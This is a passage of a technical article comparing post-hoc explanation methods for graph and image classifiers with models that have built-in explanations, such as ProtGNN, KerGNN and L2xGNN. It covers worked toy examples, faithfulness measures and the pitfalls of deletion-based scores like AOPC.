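# Comparing post-hoc explanation methods with models that have built-in explanations

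## What do post-hoc methods and models with built-in explanations each produce?

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning that tries to show people why a model gave the output it did. Most of the methods discussed here explain classifiers, which are functions that take an input, such as a photograph or a molecule, and return a score for each of a fixed list of classes. The class with the highest score is the prediction. Training adjusts the function's internal numbers, called weights, until the predictions mostly match the labels on a set of examples. A neural network can have millions of weights, and a person can learn very little from reading them about why the network classified a particular photograph as a sparrow. An explainer is any procedure that produces an explanation of a model's prediction or behaviour.

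A post-hoc method probes a trained network without changing its weights. To build in an explanation, researchers instead design and train a network in which some part of the computation is itself readable, such as a comparison with a known example. The explanation then consists of parts the model uses to compute its prediction.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *ProtGNN*, argue for built-in explanations because a post-hoc explanation can be an inaccurate or incomplete account of what the network did. Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, share this concern but add that models that explain themselves often lose accuracy by doing so. Getting a built-in explanation also means choosing a different model, whereas a post-hoc method has to work with the existing one.

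Explanations also differ in how much they cover. An instance-level explanation accounts for one prediction on one input, while a model-level explanation describes patterns the model has learned over the whole dataset. For graphs, post-hoc methods mostly work at the instance level and the best-known built-in explanations are model-level, but neither type is limited to that level. Zhang and colleagues mention XGNN, a model-level post-hoc method that generates graph patterns to raise a trained network's score for a class, and some image models have built-in explanations for individual images.

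### A small molecule and a network to classify it

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. In the carbon skeleton of methylcyclopropane, for example, atoms 1, 2 and 3 form a ring and atom 4 is bonded to atom 3, so the graph has four nodes and four edges. An example task is to classify connected carbon skeletons as "ring" or "no ring".

A graph neural network gives each node a list of numbers and updates the lists by passing messages along the edges. *GNNExplainer* (Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2019) splits each round of updates into three computations. The network first computes a message for each pair of neighbours from their current lists. It then pools the messages arriving at each node, for example by adding them up. Finally, it combines each node's pooled message with the node's old list to get a new one.

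If every atom starts with the number 1 and sends it to its neighbours, atoms 1 and 2 each receive a total of 2, atom 3 receives 3 and atom 4 receives 1. A real network also multiplies by learned weights and applies a nonlinear function, and it runs several rounds so that information travels further than one bond. To classify a whole graph, it merges the nodes' lists of numbers into one list, the graph's embedding, and passes that to a final layer.

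Even the toy version can solve the task. The pooled messages add up to 8, twice the number of bonds, and a connected molecule contains a ring exactly when it has at least as many bonds as atoms. This molecule has four of each, so the answer is "ring". A network could get every case right this way without detecting the ring itself, so an explanation that highlights the triangle may misrepresent how the network reached its answer.

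### GNNExplainer: a mask over the edges

GNNExplainer is a post-hoc method that outputs a subgraph explanation, the part of the input graph that it identifies as responsible for the prediction. Ying and colleagues define the best explanation as the small subgraph that shares the most information with the prediction. For a fixed network, this is the subgraph that minimizes the uncertainty of the network's prediction.

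Searching for it directly is hopeless beyond toy sizes. Four bonds allow 16 subsets, but 20 bonds allow more than a million. So the method relaxes the question. Instead of keeping or dropping each edge, it gives each edge a dial between 0 and 1 and turns the dials by gradient descent:

$$\min_M \; -\log P_\Phi\big(Y=y \mid G = A \odot \sigma(M),\; X\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the trained network, $y$ is the class it predicted, $A$ is the table of which nodes share an edge, and $X$ holds the node features. The mask $M$ has one adjustable number per edge. The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so an edge with a value of 0.1 carries a tenth of its usual weight. The method adjusts only $M$. One penalty on the sum of these values keeps the explanation small, and another pushes each value towards 0 or 1. The method then discards the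 edges with low values. It can learn a similar mask over node features.

For the four-carbon molecule, suppose the dials settle at 0.9 for each ring bond and 0.1 for the bond to atom 4. Keeping only the bonds above 0.5 leaves the triangle. But in the bond-counting network all four bonds matter equally, so the objective would not favour the ring over the tail.

The relaxation assumes convexity, which neural networks violate. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the method usually finds good explanations anyway. In their 2019 experiments on 4,337 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium, the masks picked out carbon rings and the chemical groups NH₂ and NO₂, which chemists already associated with mutations. However, the user partly decides how large an explanation is. Ying and colleagues set the size limit to 10 on real data, but on synthetic graphs they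 set it to the size of the correct answer, which nobody knows for a real molecule.

The method can also find a typical pattern for a whole class by aligning the explanations for many nodes in that class and taking a kind of median. Ying and colleagues call this pattern a prototype too, but unlike ProtGNN's prototypes, it is not used by the trained network.

### ProtGNN: a comparison with learned cases

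In ProtGNN a prototype is a learned reference case with which the model compares every input. The first stage is an ordinary graph neural network, the backbone, which turns the molecule into an embedding $h$ (Zhang and colleagues used embeddings of 128 numbers). The model also stores several prototypes for each class, five in their experiments, and each prototype $p_k$ is a list of the same length. A similarity score measures how close the two lists are:

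$$\mathrm{sim}(p_k,h)=\log\frac{\lVert p_k-h\rVert^2+1}{\lVert p_k-h\rVert^2+\epsilon}$$

The squared distance appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, such as 0.0001, that prevents division by zero. Suppose there is one prototype per class, and the four-carbon molecule lies at squared distance 0.1 from the "ring" prototype and 4 from the "no ring" prototype. The similarity scores are then about 2.40 for "ring" and 0.22 for "no ring". An exact match would score about 9.2.

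In the last stage, which a person can check by hand, a linear layer multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds the results to get class scores. At the start of training, the weight is 1 between a prototype and its own class and 0 otherwise. With those weights, the class scores are 2.40 and 0.22, and the usual conversion into probabilities gives "ring" about 90 per cent.

Nobody can check a prototype made of 128 numbers by hand, so during training the model repeatedly replaces each prototype with the embedding of the nearest subgraph it can find among the training graphs of the same class. This step is called projection. The search prunes nodes from training graphs step by step, following the branches that bring the embedding closer to the prototype. After projection, the prototype can be shown as a picture of that subgraph. For the "ring" class, the picture might be a three-carbon ring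 cut from a much larger training molecule, so the user sees a similarity score and a piece of a different molecule from the one being classified.

The basic model compares the whole input with each prototype and doesn't show which atoms made them similar. An extended version, ProtGNN+, adds a small network that selects the part of the input most similar to each prototype, so the user gets an instance-level subgraph as well as the model-level prototype. On molecules labelled for mutagenicity, Zhang and colleagues found prototypes that captured NO₂ groups and carbon rings, much like GNNExplainer's masks. Their dataset, MUTAG, had 188 molecules; Ying and colleagues used the same name for their set of 4,337.

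Any loss of accuracy from the prototype layer looks small, though the evidence on MUTAG is thin. When Zhang and colleagues added the layer to a graph convolutional network, a standard backbone, accuracy rose from 73.3 to 76.7 per cent. With GIN, a stronger backbone, it fell from 93.3 to 90.7 per cent. The test set is a tenth of the 188 molecules, or about 19, so each change amounts to less than one molecule. Training on another molecular dataset took 506 seconds with the layer and 178 without it.

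### KerGNN: small graphs as filters

*KerGNNs* (Feng, You and colleagues, 2022) puts the readable part earlier in the computation. The model's kernel filters are small graphs with trainable edges and node attributes. For each input node, the model compares the subgraph containing that node and its immediate neighbours with each filter. The resulting similarity scores become the node's new features, one per filter. Later layers repeat the process, and the model then sums the features over all nodes and passes the totals to a classifier.

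The measure of similarity is a graph kernel, a function that takes two graphs and returns a number. KerGNN uses the random-walk kernel, which counts the walks that two graphs have in common. A walk is a sequence of steps along edges, and it may double back. For unlabelled graphs $G$ and $H$ the kernel is

$$K(G,H)=\sum_{p=0}^{P}\lambda_p\sum_{i,j}\left[A_\times^{\,p}\right]_{ij}$$

where $P$ is the longest walk considered and $\lambda_p$ is a weight for walks of length $p$. The matrix $A_\times$ describes a third graph, the direct product of the two. Its nodes are all the pairs made of one node from $G$ and one from $H$, and two pairs share an edge when both of their members do. A walk through the product graph is therefore a simultaneous walk through $G$ and $H$, and raising the matrix to the power $p$ counts the walks of length $p$.

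Atom 1 of the four-carbon molecule has atoms 2 and 3 as neighbours, and the three form a triangle. Suppose the filter is a single edge joining two nodes, and every weight is 1. A walk of length 0 is just a starting node, so there are 3 × 2 = 6 ways to pair a node in the triangle with a node in the filter. The triangle has six walks of length 1 (three bonds, each in either direction) and the filter has two, which gives 6 × 2 = 12 pairs. The kernel up to length 1 is therefore 6 + 12 = 18, and the model records this value in atom 1's list. Feng and colleagues use each atom's number of bonds as an attribute when a graph has no labels, so their result here would be larger.

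By the same count, atom 2 scores 18, atom 3 scores 24 and atom 4 scores 8. A one-edge filter is crude because its response is always twice the number of atoms in the neighbourhood plus four times the number of bonds, so atom 3 scores highest only because it has the most neighbours. Telling shapes apart requires longer walks or informative node attributes.

The explanation is the trained filter, drawn with its unimportant edges removed. It is model-level, since the same filters apply to every input. On the 188 molecules of MUTAG, most of the filters contained rings, and Feng and colleagues took this as a sign that carbon rings matter for mutagenicity. That conclusion seems premature, because most molecules in the dataset contain carbon rings, so a ring filter may reflect what is common there. The drawing also does not show which class a strong response to the filter favours. The rings in the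 filters can also differ in size from the six-node carbon rings, because Feng and colleagues limited each filter to eight nodes.

An earlier experiment suggests that such drawings only partly resemble the shapes a model is trained to detect. In *Random Walk Graph Neural Networks* (2020), Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis introduced a forerunner of KerGNN that compares its filters with the whole input graph. They planted known shapes in random graphs, trained the model to detect them and drew the filters. For example, one planted shape had four triangles, but the two filters shown had two each.

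Part of the reason may be how the kernel is calculated. The experiment used no node attributes, and without them the kernel at each length is the number of walks of that length in the input multiplied by the number in the filter. A hexagon and a pair of separate triangles have the same number of walks of every length, so they would be interchangeable as filters, even though a person looking at the drawings would draw quite different conclusions from each.

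Researchers have since done little systematic testing of the explanations that kernel networks and prototype networks for graphs produce. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, found that earlier work mostly relied on looking at learned filters or plots of embeddings. They proposed a set of measures for both kinds of model and used the results to build a revised kernel network, xGKN.

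### The counterparts for images

The post-hoc method closest to an edge mask is Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM*. A convolutional network, the standard design for images at the time, computes a stack of feature maps, grids that record where in the picture each learned feature occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a class would change if each map became slightly stronger, and averages this gradient over the grid to get the map's weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, which produces an attribution map, an importance score for each region, on a grid as coarse as 14 × 14 that software stretches over the picture. Grad-CAM requires no retraining, whereas an older technique, class activation mapping, needed a modified network, which raised the classification error on the ImageNet photographs from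 30.4 to 33.4 per cent. On a network that already has the modified form, the two techniques give the same map, so one heatmap can count as either post-hoc or built-in. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) still uses Grad-CAM to illustrate what an explanation is.

ProtGNN drew on ProtoPNet and uses the same similarity formula. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) trained ProtoPNet to recognise 200 species of bird, with ten prototypes per species. The network divides a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and records, for each prototype, the score of the best-matching patch. In their example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. Projection ties each prototype to a patch of a real training photograph, so the user sees two image patches side by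 side, plus a heatmap of where the match occurred. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of ProtoPNet's many successors, gives the usual argument that the design is interpretable because its last layer is a simple linear model that works only from the prototypes, which stand for meaningful parts of the data.

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) describes BagNet, a network that scores small patches of an image separately and pools the scores without regard to the patches' positions. This restriction makes it possible to read each patch's contribution to the answer directly from a heatmap, but it also prevents the model from using the arrangement of parts. With patches of 33 × 33 pixels, the correct class was among the network's top five guesses 87.6 per cent of the time.

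B-cos networks avoid that restriction. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replaced each linear operation in standard image networks with an operation whose output shrinks when the input and the weights point in different directions. For any given picture, the whole stack of layers is then equivalent to a single matrix that multiplies the pixels to give the class scores. The row of the matrix for "sparrow" is the explanation of the sparrow score. Each picture gets its own matrix, so this built-in explanation is instance-level. Training pushes the weights to line up with the inputs, which is why the rows tend to look like recognisable objects instead of noise. Böhle and colleagues reported accuracy on ImageNet similar to that of the ordinary networks, and a follow-up, *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023), extended the design to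 transformers.

### What counts as a good explanation

Researchers try to measure faithfulness more often than any other quality of an explanation. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model actually computes. Dembinsky and colleagues stress that faithfulness need not go together with plausibility, which is how sensible the explanation looks to a person. A chemist would accept the triangle as the reason for calling the four-carbon molecule a ring, but for the network that compares the number of bonds with the number of atoms, this plausible explanation is not very faithful.

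Nobody can read off what a large network computes, so researchers usually test two easier properties of an explanation, sufficiency and necessity. An explanation is sufficient if keeping only the parts it names preserves the prediction, and necessary if removing those parts changes the prediction. In the bond-counting example, the three ring atoms alone have three bonds, so the network still predicts "ring". Without them, atom 4 has no bonds, and the prediction flips. The triangle therefore passes both tests, even though it gives a misleading idea of how the network reaches its answer. The tests can also reject an accurate explanation, because removing parts of a graph may create an out-of-distribution input, unlike anything in the training data. Proszewska and Siddharth note that evaluations often ignore this problem.

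Other qualities matter too. The Co-12 list, which Nauta and colleagues published in 2023, names twelve. Six concern the content of an explanation:

- correctness, which is close to faithfulness
- completeness, how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers
- consistency, whether identical inputs get identical explanations
- continuity, whether similar inputs get similar ones
- contrastivity, whether the explanation distinguishes this outcome from others
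- covariate complexity, how hard the features it mentions are to understand

Compactness, composition and confidence concern presentation, meaning the explanation's length, its format, and whether it conveys a level of certainty. The last three concern the user. Context is relevance to the person's needs, coherence is agreement with what the person already knows, and controllability is whether the person can interact with the explanation. Proszewska and Siddharth based their ten measures for graphs on Co-12.

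Researchers have proposed many ways to measure these qualities. In their survey of January 2026, Dembinsky and colleagues collected 362 publications that introduced a measure or a variant of one, and merged the measures into 41 groups. Two of the three dimensions they use to sort the groups are the quality a measure targets and how far it interferes with the model or the data, from inspecting the explanation alone to retraining the network. Faithfulness, which they call fidelity, is the most common target, with 18 groups directly aimed at it.

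The remaining dimension is the type of explanation. In *Benchmarking and survey of explanation methods for black box models*, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2023) had already grouped explainers by the form of their output, because they assumed that users start with a type of data and then choose a form of explanation for it. Dembinsky and colleagues use five types: feature attributions, concepts, examples, simpler stand-in models and explanations in ordinary language. Heatmaps and edge masks are feature attributions, and prototypes are examples. A kernel filter has no obvious place among these types because it is neither a score for parts of the input nor a case from the data.

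By their count, 15 of the 41 groups apply to all five types, or could with some adaptation, while 19 fit only one. They consider most of the measures usable for both post-hoc and built-in explanations. Even if a score can be computed for both, the scores for a mask, a prototype and a filter may not be comparable.

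## Why are subgraphs, prototypes and kernel filters hard to compare directly?

Serra and Niepert (2022) introduced L2xGNN, a graph neural network with built-in explanations, and tested those explanations against five post-hoc methods, including GNNExplainer. They left out ProtGNN and KerGNN, which also have built-in explanations. They wrote that "a direct comparison with the two methods is not possible", though some of their reasons are stronger than others.

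L2xGNN consists of two graph neural networks with a selection step between them. The first network gives each atom a list of numbers. L2xGNN then calculates the weight of each bond by multiplying its two atoms' lists entry by entry and adding up the results. An algorithm selects a set number of bonds with the largest total weight. In one version the chosen bonds must also be connected, so the algorithm starts from the heaviest bond and repeatedly adds the heaviest one that touches those already chosen. The second network passes messages only along the chosen bonds and predicts the class. Suppose the ring bonds of the four-carbon molecule have weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the bond to atom 4 has a weight of 0.4, and the algorithm selects three bonds. The second network then uses only the triangle, which is the explanation.

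Both networks learn together from the class labels. Keeping or dropping a bond is all-or-nothing, so gradient descent can't handle it directly. Serra and Niepert shift the bond weights in the direction that should reduce the error, run the selection again, and use the difference between the two selections to approximate the gradient.

### The case against comparing them

Serra and Niepert give four reasons for leaving out ProtGNN and KerGNN:

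- People can't read a prototype until the model has matched it to a training subgraph.
- A kernel filter need not correspond to any pattern in the input.
- Both models give only a general idea of which structures matter, without showing exactly which parts of a particular graph were responsible.
- Both use mechanisms that standard graph neural networks lack, so their explanations are not "faithful by design".

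Right after projection, a prototype's numbers exactly match its picture. But Zhang and colleagues ran the projection only once every 50 passes through the training data, and the prototypes kept changing in between, so a model saved just before the next projection could have prototypes that no longer fit their pictures. Other prototype models avoid this matching step. In *Towards Prototype-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Network*, Dai and Wang (2022) objected that searching for training subgraphs is slow and limits prototypes to pieces of the dataset. Their model, PxGNN, generates each prototype as a graph and compares the input with that graph.

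Filters depict the input poorly, as the hexagon and the two triangles showed. But even a filter that matches nothing in a molecule gives every atom a score that applies only to that molecule. Feng and colleagues also published "output graphs", which draw individual molecules and colour each atom by its value after the kernel layers. They thought these drawings, like the filters, pointed to carbon rings. Readers can't tell from the colour which class an atom favours, because that depends on the classifier that follows.

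The original ProtGNN paper already included the missing instance-level explanation, in a version called ProtGNN+. Its selection network takes the embeddings of two bonded atoms and a prototype, and outputs a value between 0 and 1 for the bond. Training favours bonds that make the selected subgraph resemble the prototype, and penalises a total value above 10. In one mutagenic molecule, the network selected the NO₂ group and part of a carbon ring. ProtGNN+ calculates its similarity scores from the selected subgraphs, so the selection contributes to the prediction in much the same way as L2xGNN's does.

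However, with five prototypes for each of two classes, ProtGNN+ selects ten subgraphs per molecule, and half of them are the parts that look most like the class the model rejected. To get one mask, someone has to choose between merging the ten, weighting them and keeping only the best match. Proszewska and Siddharth later developed a way to score individual nodes for both ProtGNN and KerGNN. So instance-level explanations were missing mostly because researchers hadn't published a way to produce them, and adding one didn't require changing the models.

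In *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023) applied the same measures to two kinds of prototype model and to GISST, a model that outputs a subgraph much as L2xGNN does. They suggest that a prototype explanation is faithful by construction as long as it is expressed in terms of prototypes. Translating it into atoms and bonds is usually inexact, so the resulting subgraph loses that guarantee. If they are right, the subgraph is a new explanation and has to be tested separately.

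Serra and Niepert's argument about faithfulness is the weakest of the four. An explanation only has to be faithful to the model it explains, and similarities to prototypes are part of what ProtGNN computes, however unusual its architecture. Serra and Niepert seem to use the word in two senses. When they dismiss ProtGNN and KerGNN, "faithful" means close to the computations of a standard network. Elsewhere they define a faithful explanation as a much smaller subgraph of the input that provides the only structure used in message passing. A prototype from another molecule can't meet that definition because it isn't a subgraph of the input.

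It's also unclear whether L2xGNN is any closer to a standard network. ProtGNN keeps an ordinary backbone and changes what happens after it, while L2xGNN changes which edges the backbone can use. Feng and colleagues argue that most message-passing networks are special cases of KerGNN with one-node filters and a suitable kernel.

L2xGNN's guarantee does not prevent parts of the molecule outside the explanation from affecting the prediction. Dropping a bond stops the messages along it, but the atoms at either end remain in the graph, and their features still go into the final embedding. If the task were to detect nitrogen, the network could get the answer from a nitrogen atom outside the explanation. The choice of bonds also depends on the whole molecule, because the algorithm ranks every bond before dropping any.

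Serra and Niepert scored explanations by checking which of the highlighted edges belonged to a known correct pattern. A prototype, such as a ring cut from a different molecule, has no edges in the input to check, so they would have had to convert it before scoring it this way.

### Two separate obstacles

Two explanations can differ in the form of their output, in the model they describe, in both, or in neither, and real pairs of methods exist for each case. Serra and Niepert's argument does not separate the two differences, and neither does the usual division into post-hoc and built-in methods.

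Three post-hoc methods appear in some of the pairs below. SubgraphX searches an input's subgraphs for the most important one. PGExplainer trains a small network on many graphs to pick out the edges that matter to an already trained model. GLGExplainer combines explanations of individual graphs into a description of each class. *Towards Faithful Class-level Self-explainability in Graph Neural Networks by Subgraph Dependencies* (2025) used PGExplainer's subgraphs for a trained GIN as the input to GLGExplainer, so both outputs described the same network.

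| | Same model explained | Different models explained |
|---|---|---|
| Same form of output | GNNExplainer and SubgraphX, both marking edges for one trained GIN | GNNExplainer's edge mask for a GIN, and L2xGNN's edge mask for its own prediction |
| Different forms of output | PGExplainer's subgraphs and GLGExplainer's class descriptions for one trained GIN; KerGNN's filters and GNNExplainer's mask for the same KerGNN | GNNExplainer's mask for a GIN and ProtGNN's prototypes; L2xGNN's mask and KerGNN's filters |

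When explanations have the same form and explain the same model, a difference in their scores must come from the explainers or from the measure. Most evaluations of graph explainers meet both conditions. With only one model, the change in its output can be used to compare all the explainers.

Serra and Niepert's experiment belongs in the top right cell. The five post-hoc methods explained an ordinary three-layer GIN, while L2xGNN trained the same architecture separately with the selection step inside. Serra and Niepert could score all six methods because each one marked edges, but the two networks may have learned different things. If the ordinary GIN counted bonds and L2xGNN detected rings, a mask on the ring would explain L2xGNN well but would be misleading about the GIN. The networks may also differ in how confident their predictions are, which affects any score based on probabilities.

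The second pair in the bottom left cell is useful because it compares a post-hoc explanation with a built-in one for the same model. Proszewska and Siddharth ran GNNExplainer on trained KerGNNs, so a researcher could in principle ask whether the mask or the filters explain the network better. This is hard to answer because a mask marks parts of one molecule, while a filter is a small graph that applies to all of them.

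The comparison that Serra and Niepert declined to make is difficult because the explanations take different forms and describe different models. Converting ProtGNN's prototypes into edge masks would give the explanations the same form, but they would still describe two different networks. Running GNNExplainer on ProtGNN would remove the difference in models but not the difference in form, and it would no longer compare ProtGNN with the GIN that someone might have used instead.

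The rows of the table also overlap. *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* (2023) describes PGIB, a model that learns its prototypes from the key subgraphs of its inputs. In PxGNN, the same prototype can serve as both a model-level and an instance-level explanation. It is a model-level explanation when it shows a typical member of the class "cyclic". Dai and Wang also use it at the instance level, to explain that a graph is classified as cyclic because it is most similar to that prototype. This explains one prediction without marking any part of the input, so two explanations can both be "instance-level" and still have different forms.

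### Size, detail, training and thresholds

Even two edge masks can differ in ways that affect their scores, most obviously in size. A larger explanation is more likely to be sufficient, and the whole molecule always is. Serra and Niepert let L2xGNN keep between 40 and 70 per cent of the edges and chose the proportion that gave the best predictions on held-out data. On MUTAG, this was 60 per cent with a graph convolutional network as the backbone, 50 per cent with GIN and 40 per cent with GraphSAGE, another standard network.

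Accuracy is a poor guide to the right subgraph size here. With the graph convolutional network, keeping 20 per cent of the edges gave an accuracy of 72.4 per cent and keeping 90 per cent gave 70.8 per cent, with standard deviations of around 10 points. But the size can determine what an explanation can show. At 50 per cent, L2xGNN would keep two of the four bonds in the four-carbon molecule, so it could never show the complete ring.

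Christiansen and colleagues controlled for size by comparing each explanation with a random subgraph of the same size. One of their measures is zero when the explanation alone gives the same class probabilities as the whole graph. ProtGNN scored 0.00 on MUTAG, which on its own would have made it look like the most faithful model on that dataset, but the random subgraphs also scored 0.00.

Explanations also differ in how finely they divide the input. GNNExplainer and L2xGNN can include one bond and leave out its neighbour, while KerGNN scores the whole neighbourhood of an atom at once. Atom 3's score of 24 from the one-edge filter covers all four atoms and all four bonds, so it doesn't show whether the ring or the tail mattered. Converting to a coarser unit can also change an explanation. Suppose a method highlights bonds 1–2 and 2–3 but not 1–3. If a researcher records only the atoms and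 then restores every bond between them, bond 1–3 comes back and the explanation becomes a triangle.

Designers of models with built-in explanations can train the model to be explainable, which post-hoc methods can't do. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues that post-hoc methods for language models can succeed in principle, but that ordinary training optimizes for prediction and doesn't guarantee that the model will contain the explanations they need. Access to training also affects speed comparisons. On a test set of 100 synthetic graphs, L2xGNN took 0.73 seconds to produce its explanations and GNNExplainer took 227. GNNExplainer runs a new optimization for every graph, while L2xGNN does most of its computation during training, which the timing excludes. PGExplainer is post-hoc but also trains in advance, and it took 0.64 seconds.

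Many methods output a score for each edge or node, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a score counts as part of the explanation. Where the correct explanation was known, Proszewska and Siddharth tried nine thresholds and used the one that agreed with it best. That is a reasonable way to measure how good an explanation could be, but a chemist with a new molecule has no correct explanation to check against. L2xGNN's proportion of edges was instead chosen based on the accuracy of its predictions. Comparing a mask that uses the best possible threshold with one that uses an ordinary threshold would favour the first, regardless of which explainer is better.

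### What should a fair comparison hold equal?

One possible standard is to give every method the same information. GNNExplainer works from a trained network and a single graph, PGExplainer can learn from many graphs, and L2xGNN uses the class labels throughout training. ProtGNN's explanation includes a piece of another molecule. This standard makes sense for methods that explain the same trained model, but applying it strictly to built-in explanations would remove the access to training that makes them possible.

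Another approach is to give every explainer the same task, but the choice of task can decide which explainer does best. An edge mask is suited to showing which bonds in a molecule led to the prediction, while a prototype, and perhaps a filter, is suited to showing what mutagenic molecules tend to look like. Scoring explainers on the first task would penalize the basic version of ProtGNN for not doing something it was never designed to do, though this objection would be less convincing for ProtGNN+.

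A comparison between models can depend heavily on whether they were tuned equally. Christiansen and colleagues and Proszewska and Siddharth both trained ProtGNN on a synthetic dataset in which every graph contains either a house-shaped pattern or a ring of five nodes. Christiansen and colleagues got an accuracy of 51 per cent, about what guessing would give, while Proszewska and Siddharth got 100 per cent. Their set-ups differed in several ways, including the node features, so tuning may not account for the whole gap. Still, the first result, if taken as typical, would suggest that ProtGNN was useless for this task. Christiansen and colleagues sensibly left ProtGNN out of their analysis of faithfulness on this dataset.

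Tuning can also favour a method in less obvious ways. Serra and Niepert reported two versions of L2xGNN, one that requires the chosen edges to be connected and one that doesn't, and which version did better depended on the dataset. Comparing the better version on each dataset with a single version of every competitor gives L2xGNN an extra chance to win.

The last standard is equal predictive accuracy. It matters because a model that gives every graph the same label makes every subgraph look sufficient and none look necessary. Serra and Niepert met this standard in their tests of explanations, where the ordinary GIN and both versions of L2xGNN classified at least 99.6 per cent of the graphs correctly. But two equally accurate networks can still work in different ways, as the bond-counting example showed.

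These standards can conflict. Giving two models the same tuning budget may leave one less accurate, and tuning that model until it is as accurate as the other would break the equal budget. Which standard matters more depends on the decision the comparison is meant to inform. Someone who has to explain a network already in use needs methods tested on that network, with the same information available to each. For someone still choosing a network, equalizing accuracy would be a mistake, because any accuracy lost to a built-in explanation is a drawback they need to weigh.

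## When the models differ, does a score measure the explanation or the model?

A BagNet's built-in heatmap and a Grad-CAM heatmap for an ordinary image network have the same form, so researchers can run the same test on both. Most of these tests involve removing parts of the image and recording how much the network's output changes. But removing the same patch can change two networks' outputs by different amounts for reasons unrelated to their heatmaps.

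The usual test is incremental deletion. A researcher ranks the patches of an image by their importance in the attribution map, blanks out the top one, records the network's output, then blanks out the next one too, and so on until nothing is left. If the map correctly identifies what the network relies on, the output for the predicted class should fall early. The average fall over all the steps is the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

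$$\mathrm{AOPC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f(x)-f(x_{-i})\big]$$

Here $f(x)$ is the output for the complete input, $N$ is the number of parts, and $x_{-i}$ is the input without its $i$ most important parts. A high value suggests that the top-ranked parts are necessary. Researchers can also delete the least important parts first. A low value then suggests that the remaining parts are sufficient.

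In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) counted eleven studies at leading machine-learning venues that used AOPC to compare different models. The two main faults of such comparisons are that the blanked inputs are out of distribution and that the score depends on properties of the model, such as how confident its predictions are.

### Blanked inputs are out of distribution

A network trained on ordinary photographs may misclassify one with missing pixels because it has never seen such an image. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tested a ResNet-50, a standard network design, that classified 76.68 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. They then trained new networks from scratch on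 images altered in the same way, and these reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels evidently held most of the information a network needs, so most of the original fall probably came from the input being unfamiliar.

They also made an artificial dataset in which only 4 of 16 features were informative, and deleted the uninformative features first, which is the worst possible order. Accuracy still fell quickly, so a completely wrong explanation looked like a decent one.

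Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that blanked inputs are a problem but consider this argument for it incomplete. They point out that for any one trained network, the output changed because part of the input was removed, and that a network trained on blanked inputs would be a different network. They object instead that the original network was never trained to handle such inputs, so its response depends partly on arbitrary factors such as its random starting weights.

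In their example, a language model learns to classify single words as positive or negative, and the test replaces the word with a placeholder that never appeared in training. Every importance score then depends on the model's output for the placeholder, which the training data did nothing to determine. This seems the better argument when comparing models, because two networks trained on the same data could get different scores just because they started from different random weights.

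Hase and colleagues added a second copy of each training text with most of its words removed at random, so that the model would learn to handle missing words. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets.

### The score depends on the model's confidence

Suppose a network with two classes gives "sparrow" a logit (the raw class score before conversion into a probability) that is 4 higher than the logit for "finch". The probability of "sparrow" is then 0.98. Blanking out the bird's head reduces the difference between the logits to 0 and the probability to 0.50, a drop of 0.48.

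Dividing all the network's logits by 4 doesn't change its prediction for any image or the patches' order of importance. But the margin for the complete image falls to 1, the probability falls to 0.73, and removing the head now lowers the probability by only 0.23. The division has changed the network's calibration (how well its confidence matches its accuracy), and the explanation appears half as good as before.

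The distortion doesn't always go in the same direction. If removing a patch reduces the margin from 4 to 3, the probability falls by 0.03 in the original network but by 0.05 in the rescaled one. So multiplying one network's scores by a constant wouldn't correct the comparison. In a later study, Böhle and colleagues tried to limit the problem by testing only the 250 images that a network classified correctly with the most confidence. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth object in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) that those images may not represent the rest.

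The number of features a model uses also affects the score. Edin and colleagues show this with two models that each compute a weighted sum of four features. One has weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other has 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The correct importance of each feature is its weight. If every feature equals 1 and the researcher deletes them in the correct order, the first model's output has fallen by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 after each deletion, which averages 0.75. For the second model, the totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, which average 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the model that relies mostly on one feature gets the better score.

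Edin and colleagues propose finding the highest and lowest AOPC that any deletion order could achieve for the same model and input, and reporting where the explanation's score falls between them. In the example above, both explanations would then score 1. Trying every order is impossible for long inputs, so they use a search that keeps only the most promising partial orders.

The correction was tested on twelve language models. On a set of news articles, model rankings before and after the correction correlated at only 0.25, while explainer rankings correlated at 0.90. Uncorrected scores therefore seem usable for choosing between explainers for one model, but risky for comparing models.

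The correction leaves the blanked inputs as strange as before, and scores can still differ a lot between models. The explainer DecompX had a corrected score of 0.75 on one model trained on film reviews and 0.44 on another. Edin and colleagues suspect that explainers rely on assumptions that fit some models better than others. If so, even a corrected score applies only to a particular explainer used on a particular model.

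### Retraining gives every method its own model

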